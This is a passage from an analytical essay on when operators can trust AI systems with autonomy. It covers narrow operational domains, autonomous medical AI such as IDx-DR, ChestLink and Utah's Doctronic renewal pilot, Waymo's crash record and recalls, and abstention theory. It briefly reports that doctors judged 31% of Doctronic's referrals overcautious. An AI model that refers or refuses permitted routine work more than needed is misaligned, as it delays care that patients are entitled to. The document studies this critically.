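An operator who can't trust a system with a whole job may still be able to trust it with part of one. If the operator chooses where the system works and turns away cases that don't fit, q falls, even though the system hasn't improved.

### Writing down a domain and enforcing it

Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions that a system is built for. The term comes from SAE J3016, an industry standard for automated driving. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the standard defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, location, time of day and type of road.

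Under guidance from the University of York, a developer then has to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a person or by stopping. A developer who can't demonstrate enough safety may have to narrow the conditions further, so that the vehicle can operate more reliably in fewer situations.

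Koopman and Widen think it is harder to recognise that a car has left its domain than to stop it safely. But stopping can also do harm, for example when stalled robotaxis block emergency vehicles. Routine medical work has an easier fallback, because a patient who needs a prescription or an eye test can usually wait for a doctor.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. IDx-DR, which looks for this damage in photographs of the eye, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized in any field of medicine. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites.

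The trial covered a narrow domain. Participants were aged 22 or over and had diabetes but no diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had had retinal surgery. After four hours of training, clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures with one model of camera.

A separate algorithm then checked the pictures. If they were out of focus or badly exposed, or showed the wrong part of the retina, the operator tried again, up to three times. If that failed, the operator dilated the patient's pupils and had three more attempts. The program gave a diagnosis only if the pictures passed.

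Of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis from experts, the program rejected 33 and diagnosed 819. It flagged 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite found sensitivities of 33% to 73% for ophthalmologists examining the eye directly.

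Ten of the 33 rejected patients had the disease. Rejecting them was safe only if they then saw a specialist, and fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. The 25 missed patients had passed every entry check, so restriction did not protect them.

A system built for a narrow task can also miss problems outside that task. The program did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It was not designed to find glaucoma, but an eye doctor looking for diabetic damage might notice it anyway.

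The FDA has since authorized other autonomous eye-screening systems. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that EyeArt received clearance in 2020, and that the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for its diagnoses. Because the manufacturer bears more of the loss from a mistake, it has a reason to keep the system's domain narrow. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company that makes a later system, AEYE-DS, report three trials of it on more than 1,200 patients.

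*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the makers of IDx-DR ran at eight sites when they wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. This makes the program's input quite different, though a patient would hardly notice the change.

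### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, a program by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the program on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. The program would have reported 130 of the X-rays as normal, but 10 of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. It caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports.

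About 8% of the program's "normal" reports would still have been wrong, mainly because 72% of the patients had abnormal X-rays. In a clinic where only 10% did, about one in 280 "normal" reports from a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would be wrong. The risk in a domain therefore depends on how common disease is, as well as on how familiar the cases are.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

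In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, under an agreement that waives some of the state's licensing rules. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 192 listed drugs and to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

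A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the information conflicts or the case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

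The agreement relaxes supervision in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they review every renewal after it does. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 recommended renewals that the first doctor would not yet have approved and about 87 overcautious referrals.

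A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97% of the renewals were approved by at least one of the two doctors. But because the second doctor saw only disputed renewals, that review could only raise the approval rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it failed to ask about something important.

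About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Even 250 patients without a harmful error would show only that the rate of such errors is below about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

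The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. It warned that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If the board is right, "routine renewal" is a poor description of a domain, because the paperwork can look the same whether or not the patient's condition has changed. The AI asks questions meant to find such changes, but it depends largely on what patients know and report. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considers whether to require the pilot to have access to patients' health records, and compares this with the information prescribers usually have when renewing a prescription.

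### Limits on software agents

An office agent can receive almost any request, so it is harder to write down its domain. Operators can restrict what it does instead.

With fixed task types, the agent accepts only a few kinds of requests, such as refunds for orders from the past 30 days. Ordinary software checks the order number and date before the agent receives the case. This lowers q, just as Utah's list of drugs does.

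Permissions limit what the agent can do. For example, it might be able to read a database but not change it, or to make payments only up to $50. These limits lower L even if nobody recognises that a case is unfamiliar, because the payment system blocks a $5,000 refund whatever led the agent to attempt it.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to catch mistakes. A coding agent can propose changes on a separate copy of the program, and deleted files can go to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. The folder helps only if someone notices the mistake within those 30 days. Some actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, cannot be undone.

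Limits on single actions can also protect less than they seem to. An agent that wrongly approves 2,000 refunds of $50 loses $100,000 without breaking its per-refund limit, so the operator also needs a limit on the daily total. Ordinary permissions can also be risky in combination. An agent that can both read private files and send web requests can leak those files. An agent allowed to run any code can do almost anything the computer can do.

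### When people's categories do not match the data

People define a system's domain in human terms, such as "adults with diabetes" or "dry roads by day", so a case can meet every written condition and still be unlike anything in the training data. Koopman and Widen mention the yellow tape around an emergency scene, which a car might treat as a harmless strip of plastic instead of a sign to keep out. Limiting the car to ordinary city streets doesn't exclude such a scene.

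Suppose 20 tasks in every 1,000 are unfamiliar, and 12 of them break a written condition. A perfect entry check rejects those 12 and leaves 8 unfamiliar tasks among the remaining 988, so q, the share of tasks that are unfamiliar, falls from 2% to 0.8%. Checking the same conditions more strictly can't lower q further, so the operator has to find new conditions or a way to measure unfamiliarity directly from the data.

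The Epic sepsis model is a historical example of this mismatch. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a higher score to a stay with sepsis than to one without 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the recommended type of alert setting, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

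Michigan's patients were adults in an American hospital, so any domain that a person would naturally have written down would have included them. Differences between hospitals may explain only part of the gap, since Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, and the model's use of antibiotic orders would be a flaw at any hospital.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and, as the medical news site STAT reported, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This adapts the model to each hospital, whereas restricting its domain would limit its use to hospitals whose patients resemble those in the existing training data. With either approach, a hospital needs to test the model on its own patients first.

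### Domains that drift and grow

A domain can also change while its description stays the same. Wong and colleagues found in a second study that Epic's daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the mix of patients had changed within weeks, and earlier test results were a poor guide to the new mix.

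Companies also have commercial reasons to widen a domain, since each case a system turns away loses them a customer or takes up a doctor's time. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, and that they can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Approving more would reduce unnecessary referrals but could let through cases that need a doctor. The state's AI office said publicly that it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution. Fierce Healthcare also describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases, although the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients.

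Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", TechTarget reports. After a hospital or regulator accepts a system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

Utah has gone further. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorized an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. To move to the next phase, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Four companies have such pilots, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

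Widening a domain is dangerous when operators treat evidence from the old domain as evidence about the new one. The handheld eye camera and the acne pilot both came with their own tests. Operators can also narrow a domain again, as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from freeways. The acne pilot's second phase covers up to 500 patients, so even if none of them had a serious event, the true rate could still be about one in 170.

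### A ceiling on breadth

If restriction works, the remaining limits on autonomy apply to how wide a range of cases people can leave to a system unsupervised, but not to how serious those cases may be. IDx-DR works without a doctor's review, even though the disease it detects causes blindness, because its makers could describe the cases it would handle, check the images and send other cases elsewhere.

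This ceiling matters less when more of the work fits inside a domain. ChestLink would have taken over less than a tenth of the X-rays in the Danish study, while Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in nearly three quarters of requests. The share can grow as developers test new domains, but restriction offers little for work that people value because it is new, such as research, since an entry check that rejected everything unfamiliar would reject most of the work.

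## Driverless cars as a test of the argument

By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in traffic that no one can fully anticipate. Few other high-stakes jobs have such a long public record of AI acting without a person's approval for each action. That makes driving the best test so far of whether failures in unfamiliar situations keep a system from being trustworthy.

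### Predictions from both sides

Enthusiasts expected driverless cars much sooner than they came. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people could ride in them within about five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Google's project, which later became Waymo, started in 2009 but opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020, in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

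Koopman recalls the early theory that enough data would eventually capture every edge case. Companies then spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there were too many to capture.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a restricted area. Waymo has offered this for years. Brooks was wrong if a service that relies on remote staff counts as driverless. Marcus's prediction that edge cases would persist has held up better.

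Koopman's forecast is only about how well the computer drives by itself. He thinks training cars on enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. So a low crash rate achieved with human help wouldn't refute him.

### Crashes per mile

Robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes so differently that comparing their raw reports would be misleading. Since 2021 US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated cars, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. By contrast, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that people did not report more than half of their crashes to the police in 2019.

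The three IIHS researchers read the companies' written accounts of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents that weren't real crashes, and crashes that happened off public roads or while a person was driving. This left 736 crashes. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed cases where no two did.

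They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had covered about 50 million miles. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same cities and years, and cover about 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
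|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

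The result depends on leaving out minor contacts. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 incidents in which a Waymo car was driving itself, Waymo's rate would have been well above the human rate. If they had counted only the 25 crashes they were sure about, it would have been 88% below the human rate. The comparison of injury crashes depends less on such judgments. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, and it would still be about 72% lower if all seven of its crashes with unknown injuries had hurt someone.

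Some of the difference comes from where and how the cars drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests the robotaxis spent more time on slow streets, but nobody publishes the mileage needed to adjust for it. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes people who drive drunk or distracted.

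Waymo's own comparisons cover more driving, with the first including more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any injury. It estimated that its cars had avoided 47 serious crashes, which implies that they had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. Because that count is so small, the true reduction could be lower than 94%, but probably not below about 82%. In September 2026 Waymo extended the analysis to 270 million miles and reported reductions of 95% and 82%. The figure for all injuries is close to the 81% that the IIHS researchers found with a different method, although both figures depend on mileage reported by Waymo.

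### What the mileage shows about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The federal reports for 2021 to 2024 include no fatal crash of a highly automated car. But human drivers in the same places were involved in a fatal crash only about once in 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had a 33% chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

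At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 270 million miles. Waymo's announcements combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't include a comparable figure, but at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

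If this were the only fatal crash, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would have at most one only about 2% of the time. The probability rises to 6% for at most two fatal crashes and 16% for at most three. One or two more fatal collisions in which a robotaxi was merely in the way could therefore change the conclusion. Waymo probably passed RAND's 275 million miles in July 2026, but that distance would be enough only if nobody had died.

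The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, since the two have mostly the same causes. It is weaker evidence about rare failures that could kill several people at once, such as a car driving into a road crew.

### Five recalls in a year

Waymo's cars seldom crash, but they have kept making mistakes that would embarrass a learner driver. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the incidents in the table led to five federal recalls, which are formal notices of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and can correct them by changing their software or limiting where they go, so a recall usually doesn't take them out of service.

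Press counts of these recalls disagree, and the filings can be confusing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, has June and July versions under one recall number, so it counts as one recall. The two November recalls came on the same day, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each seems to cover the whole fleet.

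| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past school buses that still had their signals on | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on weather and routes, with a final fix to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update and more remote help |
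| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | Software update |

According to NHTSA, Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of the school bus fault on 22 September 2025, and every car had the corrected software by 17 November. Before deciding on a recall, the company's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought the fix was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

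The violations continued. By early January, Austin's school district knew of 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked on 6 November 2026, and the inquiry was still open at the end of that month.

The history on freeways is similar. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated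 the software to correct both problems, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every city. At the end of November, it still had no final fix. The ban will last until the company corrects the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

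None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. But failures of the same general type recurred after repairs aimed at them, both on freeways and around school buses. The fault may be structural, or closed lanes may come in more varieties than the repair covered. The filings don't contain enough detail to tell.

### How remote help works

Waymo's remote assistants answer a car's questions by viewing the scene through its cameras and sending advice, but they don't steer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, so the computer clearly does nearly all of the driving.

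Even a small amount of help can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose that a car requests help once every 1,000 miles, and that one in 100 of those situations would end in a crash without it. The assistants would then prevent ten crashes per million miles, about eight times the crash rate of Waymo's cars in the IIHS study.

Koopman sets out four conditions for this arrangement to be safe:

- The car recognises that it needs help.
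- The assistant understands the situation, including relevant events from before the request.
- The assistant has enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve it.
- Assistants seldom make mistakes, since the car often has no way to catch them.

Most of the incidents behind the recalls look like failures to recognise the need for help. In the flood, the software detected the water and drove on. In the construction zones, it either missed the closure or gave priority to something else. The cars that passed school buses in autumn 2025 had begun to stop, then determined without help that they should go. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall over hand signals followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer and then lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. A cautious driver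 who could no longer see the officer would have waited.

The school bus incident of 12 January 2026 in Austin is different, because the car sent a question to a remote assistant. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in clear weather and daylight, and NTSB investigators found that four human drivers passed the bus while the car waited. Up to that point, the software had performed better than any of the people involved. The remote assistant then wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by a fifth human driver.

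The assistant gave the wrong answer. Investigators haven't yet explained why, but poor awareness of the scene may have contributed. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that the senator questioned in 2026 gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed it. A car that requests help because it can't determine whether the signals are active can't easily check the reply.

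A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left Waymo's human assistants without enough time to answer requests from its driverless cars. Waymo's software treats a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. Some waited in junctions and traffic lanes. Smith, a legal scholar, adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which staff answered requests may have mattered. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane, as no human driver would, should be called fully responsible for its own driving.

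If 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, each request takes a minute and 70 people are available, the last 20 cars wait four minutes before anyone looks at their requests. If more than 70 new requests keep arriving every minute, the queue grows without limit. An average of two minutes per ride is of little use when all the cars need those minutes at once. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, therefore wants companies to plan their staffing for mass disruptions. He also adds a step before the call for help, in which the car reduces the risk while it waits.

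A crash in October 2023 shows why that step matters. Another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her. The car alerted its remote centre but began to pull over without waiting for a response, and dragged her along the road. The alert was in a sense a request for help, but the car's software hadn't identified that moving was dangerous.

Koopman's claim that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of his four conditions seems too broad. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). No remote assistant could have helped in the time available. If the car should have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time, the fault was in its own driving.

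### Other companies

Every crash rate given so far is for Waymo, because it is the only company that publishes driverless mileage in a form researchers can use. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported, 38 of them in 2023. They judged that the robotaxi was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of these, compared with 16% for Waymo. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for Cruise without its mileage, and with so few cases, the difference between 22% and 16% is too small to mean much.

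Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period the IIHS researchers studied. The company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Full Self-Driving, the system Tesla sells to private owners, requires constant supervision by a person, so the enormous distances it has covered aren't evidence of how well it drives without one. Tesla, Waymo and the other five companies refused to tell the senator how often remote staff step in.

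Waymo is also the company that survived. Uber's programme ended after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after the 2023 crash. Waymo's record therefore shows what a careful, well-funded developer can achieve, but it is a poor guide to how the next developer will perform.

### Two readings of the record

Optimists can point out that robotaxis are safer than human drivers on average, despite the long tail of unfamiliar situations. This seriously weakens one version of the argument for a ceiling, which holds that a system can't be trusted with a dangerous job while it keeps failing in unfamiliar situations. Waymo's cars kept failing in such situations throughout 2026, yet their rate of serious crashes stayed far below that of human drivers.

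Both can be true because the failures are rare and usually harm nobody, so they hardly affect an average. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week in June. At that pace, it would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, when the eleven closed-lane incidents took place. That is one incident in roughly two million miles, though the rate on freeways alone must have been higher. Such failures could still be unacceptable if one of them kills a road crew.

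Results from new cities also favour the optimists. Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where the road layouts and traffic patterns are different, and had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had no serious crashes, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance. If the software had merely memorised Phoenix and San Francisco, it would probably have performed poorly in Atlanta.

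The rival reading is that this safety depends on a restricted domain and on human help. There is plenty of evidence for the restrictions. When its cars drove into floods and closed lanes, Waymo first responded by keeping them away from those conditions, and it was still doing so on freeways months after announcing a repair. Avoiding those conditions lowers q, the share of unfamiliar cases, but not the failure rate in those cases.

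The safety record is still meaningful within Waymo's restricted domain. The IIHS researchers left freeways out of the human figures too, and a passenger who crosses town on ordinary streets gets the safety benefit whether or not the car could have taken the freeway. But the record can't support predictions about places and conditions that Waymo avoids. The freeway incidents are a warning, because they began soon after the company expanded to faster roads, where its earlier evidence didn't apply.

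The contribution of remote staff to this safety is harder to determine. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) states that the cars resolve the vast majority of uncertain situations without assistance, but the company hasn't published the number of requests or what the cars would have done without a reply. During the San Francisco power cut, cars that had to wait for an answer mostly stood still and blocked traffic. Although one blackout is limited evidence, this suggests that the assistants matter at least as much for keeping the service moving as for preventing crashes.

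Waymo's record does not refute Koopman's heavy-tail argument as he stated it. He doubted that companies could reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure, and Waymo has also used simulation, a limited domain and human assistants. The record does rule out the broader claim that even this combination could not reach acceptable safety. Waymo's cars work without anyone approving each action, but nobody has shown that they would be as safe, or even useful, without human assistants.

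### How far driving carries over to other work

Safety is unusually easy to measure in driving. Police forces have recorded human crashes for decades, companies have to report crashes involving their driverless cars, and both can be counted per mile. Hardly any office keeps comparable records of how often its staff make serious mistakes, so nobody may be able to tell whether an AI agent that reviews contracts is safer than the people it replaces.

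Delays in remote help may matter less outside driving. A robotaxi that waits four minutes can block a junction, while most office tasks can wait a few hours. But the decisions that remote assistants make for robotaxis are often simple. A glance is normally enough to see whether a school bus has its lights on, although the assistant in Austin still got it wrong. Someone who has to judge whether an agent has understood a company's accounts may need hours to catch up, and helping then takes about as much work as doing the job.

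The work also differs in how much it repeats. A robotaxi fleet drives the same streets every day, and most trips closely resemble thousands of earlier ones. The driving record is therefore good evidence for similarly repetitive jobs, such as moving goods around a warehouse or reading a standard medical scan, but weaker evidence for an agent that receives a different kind of task every hour.

Waymo also controls the whole arrangement. It owns the cars, chooses the streets, employs or contracts the assistants and could take every car off the freeway within days. The developer of a general-purpose model usually controls much less, since thousands of customers connect the model to their own tools and decide what to delegate. Each customer would have to set limits, watch for failures and pay someone to answer questions. Koopman expects businesses to feel pressure to do this cheaply, with poorly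 qualified staff, and to blame the AI when something goes wrong.

The timescale of driverless cars may be the part of their history that applies least to other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that safety limited how fast driverless cars could improve. But developers can test a coding agent on millions of programs overnight without putting anyone in danger. Where the work is physical or the harm can't be undone, as in surgery, developers face the same slow process that Waymo did.

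## The theory of knowing when not to act

In most of the incidents behind Waymo's recalls, a car carried on when it should have stopped or asked for help. A system that always recognised such cases could be safe without knowing how to handle them. Abstention means declining to act and passing the case to someone or something else. It leaves the system's skill unchanged but raises d, the share of failures caught in time.

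In theory, knowing when not to act is sometimes much easier than making the system robust and sometimes no easier, depending largely on what the system can observe before it has to decide. It can be easier when the danger is visible. For example, a learner who can't drive on ice can still recognise ice.

### Coverage, risk and Chow's rule

A selective predictor combines a model with a selector that accepts or rejects each case. Its coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate among those. A stricter selector usually lowers both, and a plot of one against the other is called the risk–coverage curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out this trade-off for several settings. As *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts, a 2017 experiment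 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, got the error rate down to 2% by answering only 60% of the cases. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses.)

The curve depends on how well the selector ranks cases. If a model is right 90% of the time, a perfect selector removes every error by rejecting 10% of cases. A selector that rejects at random leaves the error rate among accepted cases at 10%, no matter how many it rejects.

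Where to set the threshold depends on costs. Suppose the system's chance of being right is p, an error loses L and abstaining costs c. Acting costs (1 − p) × L on average, so it is at least as good as abstaining if (1 − p) × L ≤ c, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − c/L

This is Chow's rule, which dates to 1957 work on character recognition. It applies the break-even rule for reviews to one case at a time instead of a whole class of tasks. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as abstaining, the system should act only when it is at least 99.9% likely to be right.

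The rule depends on the true probability of being right, but a system has only an estimate. If its estimate is 99.9% on unfamiliar cases but it is right in only 90% of them, acting leads to an average loss of 100, compared with 1 for abstaining. Even a small share of such cases can cause more loss than all the others combined. If 20 tasks in 1,000 are of this kind and the system is right 99.95% of the time on the other 980, the expected loss from acting is 2,000 on the 20 and 490 on the 980.

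| Policy | Cost of 980 familiar tasks | Cost of 20 unfamiliar tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand every task to a person | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Act on every task | 490 | 2,000 | 2,490 |
| Act on familiar tasks only | 490 | 20 | 510 |

A system that can't recognise unfamiliar tasks is worse than no system, even though it is excellent at 98% of the work. It has to recognise at least 16 of the 20 unfamiliar tasks for delegation to be worthwhile, even if it never rejects a familiar task by mistake.

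*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Separate thresholds can correct errors that developers have measured, but developers can't measure errors on a kind of case they have never seen.

### Why calibration breaks

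Developers can calibrate a system by comparing its stated confidence with its actual results on cases they held back from training. They then correct the difference, so that the system is right in 99% of the cases where it states 99% confidence. The correction is accurate on average for the mix of cases used to make it.

A system can be well calibrated on average and still be dangerously overconfident in unfamiliar cases. Suppose it states 99% confidence in each of 10,000 cases, and is right in 99.1% of the 9,900 familiar ones and 90% of the 100 unfamiliar ones. It is right 99% of the time overall, so it passes a calibration test. If unfamiliar cases then grow to half of the total, its accuracy falls to about 95%, while its stated confidence stays at 99%.

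A classifier's confidence often doesn't fall when a case looks strange. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Confidence measures how clearly the evidence favours one known answer over the others. A program that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane happens to have one of the features that separate dogs from cats. It can also be unsure about an ordinary picture that is hard to label.

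Other detectors use a model's internal features to measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance method ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training had not required the model to tell dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned the features that distinguish them.

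Li and colleagues also tried to find the best result any such method could achieve with four larger image models. They trained a simple classifier on the models' features, using real examples of the unfamiliar images, which an ordinary detector never gets. It still couldn't fully separate the harder sets from familiar images. Keeping only the most useful features improved the distance method by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made it worse at detecting others. A more complex classifier might have found differences that the simple one missed, so some of the errors that Li and colleagues call irreducible may be avoidable. Still, a detector built from a model's own features is likely to miss the same differences the model does.

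### Conformal prediction

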